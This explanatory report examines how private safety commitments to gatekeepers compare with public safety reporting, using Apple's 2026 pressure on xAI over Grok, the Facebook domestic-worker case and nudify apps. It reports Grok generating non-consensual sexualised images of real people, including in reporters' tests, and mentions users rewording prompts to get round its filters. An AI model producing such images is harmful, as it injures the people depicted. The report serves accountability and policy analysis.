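# Private safety commitments and public safety reporting by AI developers

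## What are private safety commitments and public safety reporting?

In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, that it could remove the chatbot app Grok from the App Store unless xAI stopped Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. xAI revised the app, and Apple rejected changes it thought insufficient before approving a version it judged substantially improved. The public learned of the warning in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to three US senators on 30 January, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

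Whatever xAI promised Apple in those weeks was a private commitment, which is a safety promise that a developer makes to a gatekeeper or an official and does not publish. A gatekeeper is a private body whose refusal can cut a developer off from users, money or infrastructure. App stores, payment processors and the cloud companies that host AI systems are all gatekeepers. Confidential remediation is work a developer does to fix a safety problem under the supervision of a gatekeeper, regulator or tester, without anyone telling the public. Public safety reporting is the publication of safety frameworks, system cards, incident reports and audit findings.

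A public statement is not necessarily public safety reporting. xAI told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes. This statement set out a rule for users but did not explain what failed in January or what the company changed. Those facts were part of the transparency gap, which is the safety-relevant information that a developer or gatekeeper has but the people affected cannot see. Until April, the gap also included Apple's finding that Grok had broken Apple's guidelines.

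### What the public documents contain

A safety framework is a developer's standing description of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), lists the subjects that the largest developers have to cover, and the list is a fair guide to what frameworks contain. The developer describes how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which protections it then applies and how it reviews both before release. It also describes when it brings in outside testers, how it guards the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) and how it responds to serious incidents. The likely readers are officials, researchers, journalists and other developers.

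A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. It reports what happened when the developer applied its general framework to that model. Under SB 53, the card must include basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Businesses deciding whether to build on a model have as much reason to read the card as researchers do.

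Incident reports describe specific events. On California's form, developers give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it arose from their internal use of the model. A developer may disclose an incident to the people affected, to the authorities or to the public. SB 53 is a transparency law, but incident reports under it go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law.

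Outsiders also keep incident records. OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, with a summary marked as AI-generated. Such a record can establish that harm occurred, but the developer usually has the detailed explanation of why the safeguards failed.

In an external audit, an independent body examines a developer's safety claims using non-public evidence, which a researcher testing the public product doesn't have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see model internals, training processes and governance records, interview staff, and examine the company's practices as well as its statements. The audit report would give the scope of the work, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Boards, executives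 and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. A good auditing arrangement therefore makes the conclusions public while keeping the evidence private.

None of these documents has to cover the harm that a particular reader cares about. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, roughly a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Sexualised images of real people would not ordinarily qualify, so a developer could publish everything the statute requires without mentioning them. Apple's guidelines, which prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, did cover such images, and this is an advantage of the private channel.

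### Accountability, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. This definition is narrower than common usage, which often treats publication and accountability as the same thing. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, but his definition can reasonably be extended to companies.

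The relationship has three parts: information, questioning and consequences. The information must include reasons, especially after a failure, and propaganda does not count. Questioning means the forum can challenge the actor's account. Consequences can take forms other than fines. Many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and some forums can veto the actor's decisions. Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens thinks they do, because the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information.

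By this standard, Apple held xAI to account. It required the developers of X and Grok to produce a plan for better moderation, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It examined their updates and objected to what it found. It also rejected a submission, which is a veto in Bovens's sense, and kept removal from the App Store as an option. The private channel therefore gave Apple all three parts of accountability. But the women whose photographs Grok's users had altered got no explanation through it, could not challenge xAI's account, and had no say in whether the remedy was good enough.

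MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) recounts that the senators had written to Apple and Google in January, asking them to take down X and Grok until X dealt with its policy violations. In its reply, Apple had to explain its own conduct to elected representatives, and the public eventually learned of its threat to remove Grok through that letter.

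A private gatekeeper can use its power over a developer without making the developer accountable, even to the gatekeeper. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders and financial incentives. For example, an app store that orders a developer to delete a feature without asking for an explanation controls the developer's conduct but doesn't learn why the feature was there or what else might be wrong.

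Publication has nearly the opposite weakness, because anyone can read a system card but nobody in particular has to scrutinise it, and a reader who finds a gap has no right to an answer. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, but not as accountability itself. He is also doubtful about accounts that public bodies give to society at large, because the possibility of judgement and sanction is often missing.

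### Who can do what with safety information

How useful a fact about a model is depends on what the recipient can do about it. The table describes recipients' typical powers, which vary by contract and country.

| Recipient | What it can see | What it can ask | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The product, and whatever the developer submits in support of it | For explanations, changes or a plan, as a condition of service | Reject an update, or suspend or remove the product |
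| Regulator | Published documents, and reports that developers must file by law | Questions within its legal powers | Investigate, seek penalties, and sometimes pass reports to other authorities |
| Auditor | Non-public evidence within the agreed scope | For records, system access and staff interviews | Publish or withhold a favourable conclusion, and recommend changes |
| Public | Published documents, and the product's visible behaviour | Anything, usually with no right to an answer | Stop using the product, complain, campaign, vote, or sue where the law allows |

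An auditor may see more than anyone else outside an AI company and still have no power to compel changes. This is less of a problem if another body can act on the auditor's findings. Bovens observes that audit offices and ombudsmen commonly depend on someone else, such as a parliament, to do this. AI auditing could work the same way, with an auditor finding the fault and a regulator or gatekeeper imposing the consequence, but the findings have to reach them. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now tend to grant auditors access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence whether the results are published.

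### Five tests of a commitment

A safety commitment, private or published, deserves to be relied on to the extent that it is specific, checkable by outsiders, damaging for the developer to break, lasting, and informative to others.

A promise is specific if two fair-minded readers would agree on whether the developer had kept it. An example is "Our image tool will refuse to undress any real person in a photograph." Apple's demand, which 9to5Mac describes as "a plan to improve content moderation", is too vague to meet this test as publicly reported, though Apple may have set more exact terms in private. Published commitments can be just as vague. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

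If a developer promises to publish a system card on the day it releases a model, anyone can check by looking at its website. A promise to assess the dangers of using a model inside the company is close to impossible to check unless an auditor or regulator has access. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the California statute, which binds developers to their own commitments, provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's suspicions.

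Outsiders cannot even read the text of a private commitment. In April, NBC News documented dozens of recent cases in which Grok had still sexualised people without their consent, but its reporters could not show whether xAI had broken its private commitment to Apple.

Private commitments can be backed by a strong penalty. Losing its place in the App Store would hurt a developer, so the threat of removal is a deterrent to breaking a promise, as long as the developer believes it. A pledge in a blog post that carries no penalty and that no one monitors lacks this deterrent. Statutory fines fall in between. Under SB 53, a large developer that departs from its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The statute counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

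The clearest examples of safety commitments failing to last come from "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), a press release from November, describes a common tactic in which the app passes the store's review and the developer then adds the nudifying tool in an update. A commitment would last if it covered every later version and required a fresh check after each substantial change. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

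A commitment is informative to others if people outside the bargain can learn from it. Suppose a developer publishes an account of how users got round its image filter. Another company with a similar tool can test its own filter the same afternoon. A repair known only to Apple and xAI teaches that company nothing. This is the benefit that Bovens has in mind when he argues that a public process shows others in similar positions what people expect of them and what works. (It can also show abusers what works, which is one of the better reasons for keeping some details back.)

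The tests measure how far others can rely on a commitment, not whether it requires enough of the developer. A developer could promise to name its outside testers in every system card, keep that promise for a decade under threat of heavy fines, and still release dangerous models throughout.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who thinks Apple handled Grok well might mean that private pressure works, or that it can replace public reporting. The second claim is much larger and needs different evidence.

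Defenders of private pressure have to show that the developer changed course because of the gatekeeper and that harm fell as a result. In January, xAI also faced pressure from lawmakers, advocacy groups and hostile press coverage, so the timing of its changes does not show whether the gatekeeper caused them.

Whether private commitments can replace public reporting depends on what public reporting is for. Even if Apple's warning had fully succeeded, a school choosing between chatbots would still have nothing to compare, and a rival developer with the same flaw would not have been told about it. Nobody could properly judge Apple either. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, the campaigner Jenna Sherman (2026) objects that both companies still host Grok, but neither she nor Apple's defenders can see the evidence on which Apple approved the app.

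The shortcomings of publication do not justify replacing it with private commitments either. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a similar scheme, in which confidential access also supports a public account: companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies get the power to verify it.

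Private pressure may also need public information to start. Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after it received complaints and saw news coverage of the images. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several nudify apps in July, after it faced legal action for allegedly letting such tools stay in the App Store. A gatekeeper that knew only what developers chose to tell it in confidence might not have acted in either case.

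## What did Apple's private pressure on xAI change?

Apple probably forced at least one extra round of safety changes to the Grok app in January 2026. The evidence that its pressure caused the larger fall in sexualised images on X, Musk's social network, is much weaker, because regulators in several countries were pressing X at the same time.

People could tag the Grok account in a public post on X, and it would reply with an image anyone could see, or they could use the standalone Grok app or website in private. The public account improved sooner than the standalone chatbot, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

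### The surge of images

The surge began in late December 2025, when many X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone else's post and have it edit the photograph, the television station KEYT reported. Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thought adult-content creators may have started the trend by asking Grok for sexualised images of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had never appeared to consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites industry watchdogs who said users were making thousands of these requests an hour at the peak in early January.

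The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published an estimate on 22 January of how many sexualised images Grok had made on X. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok had made there over 11 days, and counted 12,995 (65 percent) as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about 3.0 million, the figure in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

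CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. This total corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample. Even if the sample was random and the classification perfect, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the estimate is too uncertain to support 23,000 as a minimum.

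The total of 3 million is not a count of victims either, because it includes any images that people made of themselves. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, or try to determine consent. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts, or 41 percent of those it examined, contained sexualised images of women. Its review covered nine days and counted only images of women, so its lower figure is compatible with CCDH's.

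Both counts cover only images that Grok posted on X, not what people made in the standalone app, which was the product Apple came closest to removing. So there is no public baseline for the app, which Apple later judged to have improved.

### From the senators' letter to Apple's approval

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján sent their request to Apple and Google on 9 January. They wrote that ignoring X's behaviour would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". They also pointed out that both companies defend their control over apps, in public and in court, by claiming that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Wyden's office, adds that researchers had reportedly traced more than 70 sexualised images of children to the Grok app since August.

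According to 9to5Mac's description of Apple's reply of 30 January, Apple rejected Grok twice before approving it. Apple said the changes in the first update "didn't go far enough". xAI then submitted new versions of X and Grok. Apple accepted X, which it decided had "substantially resolved its violations", but rejected Grok again, this time warning that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store".

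All of this happened within about a month, but the quoted passages don't date the individual steps. It is not publicly known when Apple first contacted xAI, issued the removal warning or approved the final version.

More than ten weeks passed before NBC News reported on the letter in mid-April. The press accounts do not reproduce the moderation plan. X responded with a statement listing its safeguards against sexualised deepfakes: continuous monitoring of public use, real-time analysis of attempts to evade the rules, frequent model updates and prompt filters. The statement, which MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* reproduces, gave no figures on how well any of these worked.

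### How well did the fixes work?

The fixes greatly reduced the flood of images on X and did much less, at first, to the standalone chatbot.

X's first restriction, on 9 January, limited image editing to paying users. Subscribers could still use the feature to undress people, and the web version of Grok continued to produce graphic sexual images for free, according to Futurism. X restricted the feature itself on 14 January. More than a week later, the standalone Grok app was still undressing real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Apple likewise found that X had mostly dealt with its violations while Grok had not.

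Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and UK, ran the most informative test of Grok. They gave it fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. In the first batch, between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they told it they would use the images to degrade the person.

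The reporters then asked X and xAI for comment. On 27 and 28 January, five days after first asking for comment, they ran 43 more prompts, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of them. The success rate for these requests had fallen from 82 percent to 67 percent. With batches this small, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. If the fall was real, Grok was still fulfilling two in three requests from people who said the subject objected. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

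Some of Grok's apparent refusals may not have come from safeguards. Sometimes it gave no response or a generic error message, and sometimes it made pictures of different, apparently invented people. It replied that a request was inappropriate only seven times. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so xAI may have successfully blocked the worst material. But when they gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, none produced an image, so the industry evidently knew how to prevent such images and xAI had not done it.

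The dates of the second batch are awkward for Apple, which told the senators on 30 January that it had approved the final version of Grok. If Apple gave that approval before 27 January, it approved an app whose underlying chatbot then failed most of the Reuters prompts. If it gave the approval later, xAI had only two or three days after those results to produce a version that satisfied Apple. xAI may also have applied stricter rules to the iPhone app than to whichever version the reporters used.

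Later checks found fewer images but continuing workarounds. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes safeguards that stopped the more obvious requests but failed against creative prompting. In April, NBC News documented dozens of cases, all from the previous month. There were far fewer images than in January, but some users had learned to ask for towels, sports bras, bunny costumes or skintight superhero outfits. The need for such workarounds is some evidence of improvement, because in mid-January a reporter could ask for a picture of a woman in a bikini, say that she had not agreed, and still get it.

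In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links generated by Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. Dozens led to nonconsensual sexualised images or videos of women, including celebrities and a US politician, according to AI Directory's *WIRED finds Grok Imagine hosting nonconsensual sexual deepfakes*. xAI and X did not reply to WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from Grok's website and X took down the links for breaking its rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. So five months after Apple's approval, xAI was still removing such images only after journalists had found them.

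The April and June reviews show that failures continued, but not how often, because the journalists were collecting examples of failures. Only Reuters reported how many requests it made. If Reuters had rerun its prompts in April, the results would have been a fair measure of how much the chatbot had improved since January.

### Did Apple cause the changes?

MacRumors calls Apple "the instigator of the changes". Apple was one of several bodies that could hurt xAI or X that month, though, and the others acted in public:

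- On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain its actions. X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.
- By 6 January Grok faced a backlash from governments around the world, as Chan reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026). Some of them demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.
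- Malaysia and Indonesia imposed blocks on 11 January, which Indonesia later lifted.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of the images, in a letter that the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes. He said that he appreciated the steps xAI had taken in recent days, The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports, but he sent the order anyway.
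- On 26 January the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- Throughout the month, advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to drop both apps.

The timing of X's restrictions does not show that Apple, rather than regulators or senators, prompted them. X introduced its paid-only limit on 9 January, which was both Ofcom's deadline and the date of the senators' letter. It imposed the stronger restrictions on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case and the same day Bonta announced his. Apple's demand for a plan may have come before all of these events or in the middle of them.

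X stopped Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and added further limits only in places "where such content is illegal". Those further limits look like a response to governments rather than to Apple, because they follow national law. Apple's rule against offensive content applies whether or not an image is legal in a particular country.

Apple's pressure is a more likely cause of the later changes to the standalone app. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government actions. UK law limited the regulator's ability to investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), so its case concerned the spread of deepfakes on X. The Commission's new case also concerned the use of Grok within X. Neither case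 covered the standalone app, but Apple refused to approve an update to it until xAI made further changes. The second rejection very likely affected what xAI submitted next.

Even here, Apple was not the only source of pressure, because Bonta had addressed his order to xAI itself. No one has published the differences between the version Apple rejected and the one it approved. They might have been substantial new safeguards or a few more blocked words. A test could have separated Apple's influence from everyone else's by sending identical requests to the iPhone app, the Android app and the website. If only the iPhone app had refused them, Apple would have been the obvious explanation. None of the tests above made that comparison.

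### Where the official cases stand

Apple got its changes within weeks, while the official investigations have taken far longer. As of its latest update on 14 October, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content, and that it aims to publish another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers withdraw from a service, or make internet providers block it.

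The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open and as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect the same week.

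In California, Bonta said on 17 February that his office was in discussions with xAI and still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* marks the case as under investigation and lists no formal step after the January letter.

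The regulators may have had an effect despite these delays. A company may change its product when an investigation begins to avoid a later fine, and X's 14 January restrictions may be an example. The regulators also kept up the pressure after Apple had given its approval. In October, Ofcom reported that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had introduced more restrictions on the standalone Grok service in the UK. The restrictions prevent users there from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, and stop Grok's companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

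### What "substantially improved" leaves unknown

In its two approvals, Apple said that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had "substantially improved". An app that had been producing thousands of abusive images an hour could improve substantially and still break the rules. In the passages the press has quoted, Apple did not say that Grok had come into compliance, although it had earlier told xAI that the app was "out of compliance".

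Apple has also not explained whether it required Grok to refuse all sexualised edits of real people, only nude ones, or only those that a user could get with a simple request. The senators had cited Apple's rule against "overly sexual or pornographic material" and its right to remove apps that are offensive or "just plain creepy", according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. A picture of a fully clothed colleague altered to show him in a bikini might break the second rule without breaking the first.

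No public source describes how Apple tested the app. A reviewer who saw it refuse ten blunt requests might reasonably have called it substantially improved, but a team that spent a week rewording its requests, as Grok's users did, could have disagreed about the same version. The result also depends on how many prompts the testers tried, whether they used photographs of real people, and whether they tested the image and video tools as well as the chatbot.

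Apple's approval in January is weak evidence about the app in June, because xAI can change the model on its servers without sending Apple a new app, and each change could strengthen or weaken the protections. X's April statement listed "frequent model updates" among its safeguards. Apple may have rechecked Grok after NBC's review or WIRED's findings, but it has not said so publicly. xAI was also pursuing antitrust claims against Apple until September, when it dropped them on undisclosed terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The dispute is another reason to want evidence for Apple's verdict that comes from neither company.

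Ofcom has also kept some information secret. It refused a request for X's response to its enquiries, citing an absolute exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which applies regardless of the public interest. But it has been more open than Apple about its tests and about some of the repairs it obtained. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok on X over the following weeks, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. During the investigation it found that some accounts without verified ages could still see age-restricted pornography on X. It published the fault and the fix, and said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

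X has also shown that it can make a measurable safety promise. In May it publicly committed to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content from UK users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. It agreed to give Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, and Ofcom is checking the data against its own tests. In October Ofcom reported that X had met the time limits in the first quarter, but that it still had concerns about how effectively X was removing illegal material. A comparable promise about Grok would state which edits of real people it must refuse, what failure rate is acceptable, and who will retest it after each model update.

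## When will a gatekeeper enforce a safety promise?

A gatekeeper will enforce a safety promise if it can find out that the developer has broken the promise, and if punishing the developer would harm the gatekeeper less than doing nothing. Apple probably met both conditions with Grok in January 2026, when news coverage had already exposed the problem and made inaction embarrassing. Without such coverage, a gatekeeper can easily fail to meet one or both conditions.

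### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who could refuse to help a fraudulent client is a typical case. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for forcing such people to act:

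1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties against the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

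Kraakman was writing about gatekeepers with a legal duty, whereas Apple was enforcing its own guidelines when it threatened xAI. The second condition has to be reversed for a volunteer like Apple, which must have its own reason to act. A store with little reason to act will probably do nothing, and this is when Kraakman would consider bringing in the law.

The first condition fits the makers of small "nudify" apps better than it fits xAI. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 investigation by the American watchdog Tech Transparency Project, traced some of these apps to developers in Singapore, Indonesia and the Chinese province of Henan. A California prosecutor would struggle to fine a developer in Henan, but Apple can remove the app. Regulators can reach xAI, a large American company, so the main argument for relying on Apple in its case is that Apple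 is faster.

Each kind of gatekeeper has a different weakness under the third and fourth conditions. An app store controls what people install on their phones, but Grok's website continued to produce sexualised images regardless of what Apple did to the app. A payment processor can cut off a developer's income on the web as well, but it sees only payments, not images, and has no leverage over a free product. A cloud host could stop a model from running if the developer rents its computers and cannot quickly move elsewhere, but it may know little about what users ask the model to do. A large customer can write safety terms into its contract and test the product for its own purposes, but it cannot see how everyone else uses the product.

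Kraakman also distinguished the roles gatekeepers can play, which Zittrain summarises as whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple check, and a chaperone uses a long relationship to monitor and influence a client. Apple was a bouncer when it rejected Grok's updates and something of a chaperone when it asked for a moderation plan. Apple told the senators about the violations only after they wrote to it.

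App review may be enough to keep out nudify apps, because a reviewer can upload a photograph, ask the app to undress the person and look at the result. Finding out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and much more time. App reviewers would be poor judges of that, however much power they have to remove apps.

### The arithmetic of a kept promise

In a simple model, a developer that cares only about money keeps its safety promise if the safeguard costs less than the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss that punishment would bring. In an invented example, the safeguard costs $10 million and removal from a store would cost the developer $100 million, so the developer keeps its promise only if the chance of removal exceeds 10 percent.

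That chance equals the chance that the store detects a broken promise times the chance that it follows through once it knows.

| Invented case | Detection | Follow-through | Chance of removal | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store checks often and usually means it | 50% | 40% | 20% | $20m | Keep the promise |
| Store checks less | 20% | 40% | 8% | $8m | Break it |
| Store checks often but seldom acts | 50% | 10% | 5% | $5m | Break it |
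| Store sees everything but seldom acts | 100% | 8% | 8% | $8m | Break it |

In the last case, better monitoring doesn't help. If the developer thinks the store will follow through less than one time in ten, even perfect detection won't make the safeguard worthwhile. Likewise, a store that always follows through has to catch more than one breach in ten to make the safeguard worthwhile.

Whether a gatekeeper follows through depends on what removal would cost it. A store that removes a popular app may lose commission, annoy its own users and end up in court. If it leaves the app up, it may face bad press and legal trouble. Suppose the developer thinks this trouble could cost the store anything from zero to $20 million, with every figure equally likely. If removal would cost the store $4 million, there is an 80 percent chance that the store will prefer removal. If removal would cost it $18 million,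 the chance is only 10 percent. With detection at 50 percent, the developer's expected loss falls from $40 million to $5 million, and it stops paying for the safeguard, even though the app, the checks and the official penalty haven't changed.

A smaller punishment can therefore deter more than a larger one. Suppose that rejecting an update would cost the developer $30 million and the store almost nothing, so the store would do it 90 percent of the time. The developer's expected loss is then $13.5 million, which is enough to make it keep its promise. The expected loss from the reluctant store's threat of removal was only $5 million. Apple twice rejected updates to Grok without removing the app, and those rejections may have been more persuasive than the threat of removal.

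The model omits developers who would keep a promise out of conscience or concern for their reputation. It also assumes that everyone knows what counts as a breach.

### Facebook and the trade in domestic workers

In October 2019 Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from the App Store because people were using them to buy and sell domestic workers, mostly in the Middle East. BBC News Arabic had just exposed the trade. The most detailed account of Facebook's response is Duffy's *Facebook has known it has a human trafficking problem for years*, a 2021 CNN report that draws on internal company documents.

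Facebook had known about the problem since at least March 2018, when staff flagged Instagram profiles dedicated to selling workers. It took no action then because, according to an internal report, its policies did not cover the violation. A spokesman told CNN that the company did have a policy against human exploitation at the time. After the BBC shared its findings before publication, Facebook removed 703 Instagram profiles. Apple made its threat on 23 October. Over about a week, Facebook acted against more than 130,000 pieces of Arabic content, widened its policy and launched tools to search for such material in Arabic and English. An employee later wrote that losing the App Store could have had "potentially severe consequences to the business".

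This is better evidence of a gatekeeper's influence than anything public about Grok, because Facebook's own staff described the work as a response to Apple. But Apple may not deserve all the credit, since Google raised the same concerns, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Threatened to Ban Facebook Over Human Exploitation on Instagram* (2021).

Apple's threat worked even though carrying it out would have infuriated millions of iPhone owners. This is consistent with the model because Facebook had so much to lose. If removal would cost a developer $1 billion instead of $100 million, a $10 million safeguard is worth buying once the chance of removal passes 1 percent, rather than 10 percent. A large developer may therefore buy the safeguard even if it doubts that a store would ever remove it.

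The improvement did not last well. Facebook publicly promised to crack down and Apple relented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple threatened to ban Facebook over concerns it facilitated buying, trading maids* (2021), but Facebook admitted in internal documents that it was "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity". Two years after the threat, a search for the Arabic word for maids still brought up accounts with photographs, ages and prices. In February 2021 Facebook's researchers reported that the company lacked robust detection in English and Tagalog, although many of the victims came from the Philippines. Neither news account mentions a second threat from Apple. A company can delete a backlog in a week of intense work, but it has to keep spending to build good detection in another language, and Facebook had less reason to do so once the risk of a ban had passed.

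Secrecy probably made matters worse. The public learned of Apple's threat only in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. Representatives of Frances Haugen, the former employee who had disclosed the documents, told the US securities regulator that investors would have wanted to know about the threat. People trying to protect the workers would have wanted to know too. By 2021 the Philippine government had a team searching Facebook posts every day, and it could have sent its findings to Apple as well as to Facebook. A gatekeeper that keeps its threat private loses the help of the people best placed to tell it that the developer is no longer keeping its promise.

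### The nudify apps

Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people, but such apps were easy to find in both stores in January 2026. Tech Transparency Project searched the stores for words such as "nudify", added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women. It found 64 offending apps, of which 55 were in Google's store, 47 were in Apple's, and 38 were in both. Grok was the first result below the advertisement when the investigators searched Apple's store for "nudify".

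Apple and Google both asked for the list. Apple then told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, though the investigators counted 27, and Google removed 31. So the stores were willing to act against these developers once someone else had found the apps. At least the most blatant ones were easy to find.

The clean-up was incomplete. Similar searches in April found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40 percent of them could show women nude or scantily clad, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from the watchdog's parent organisation. The stores ran ads for some of these apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nonconsensual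 nudes. Another 16 blocked only some of the attempts.

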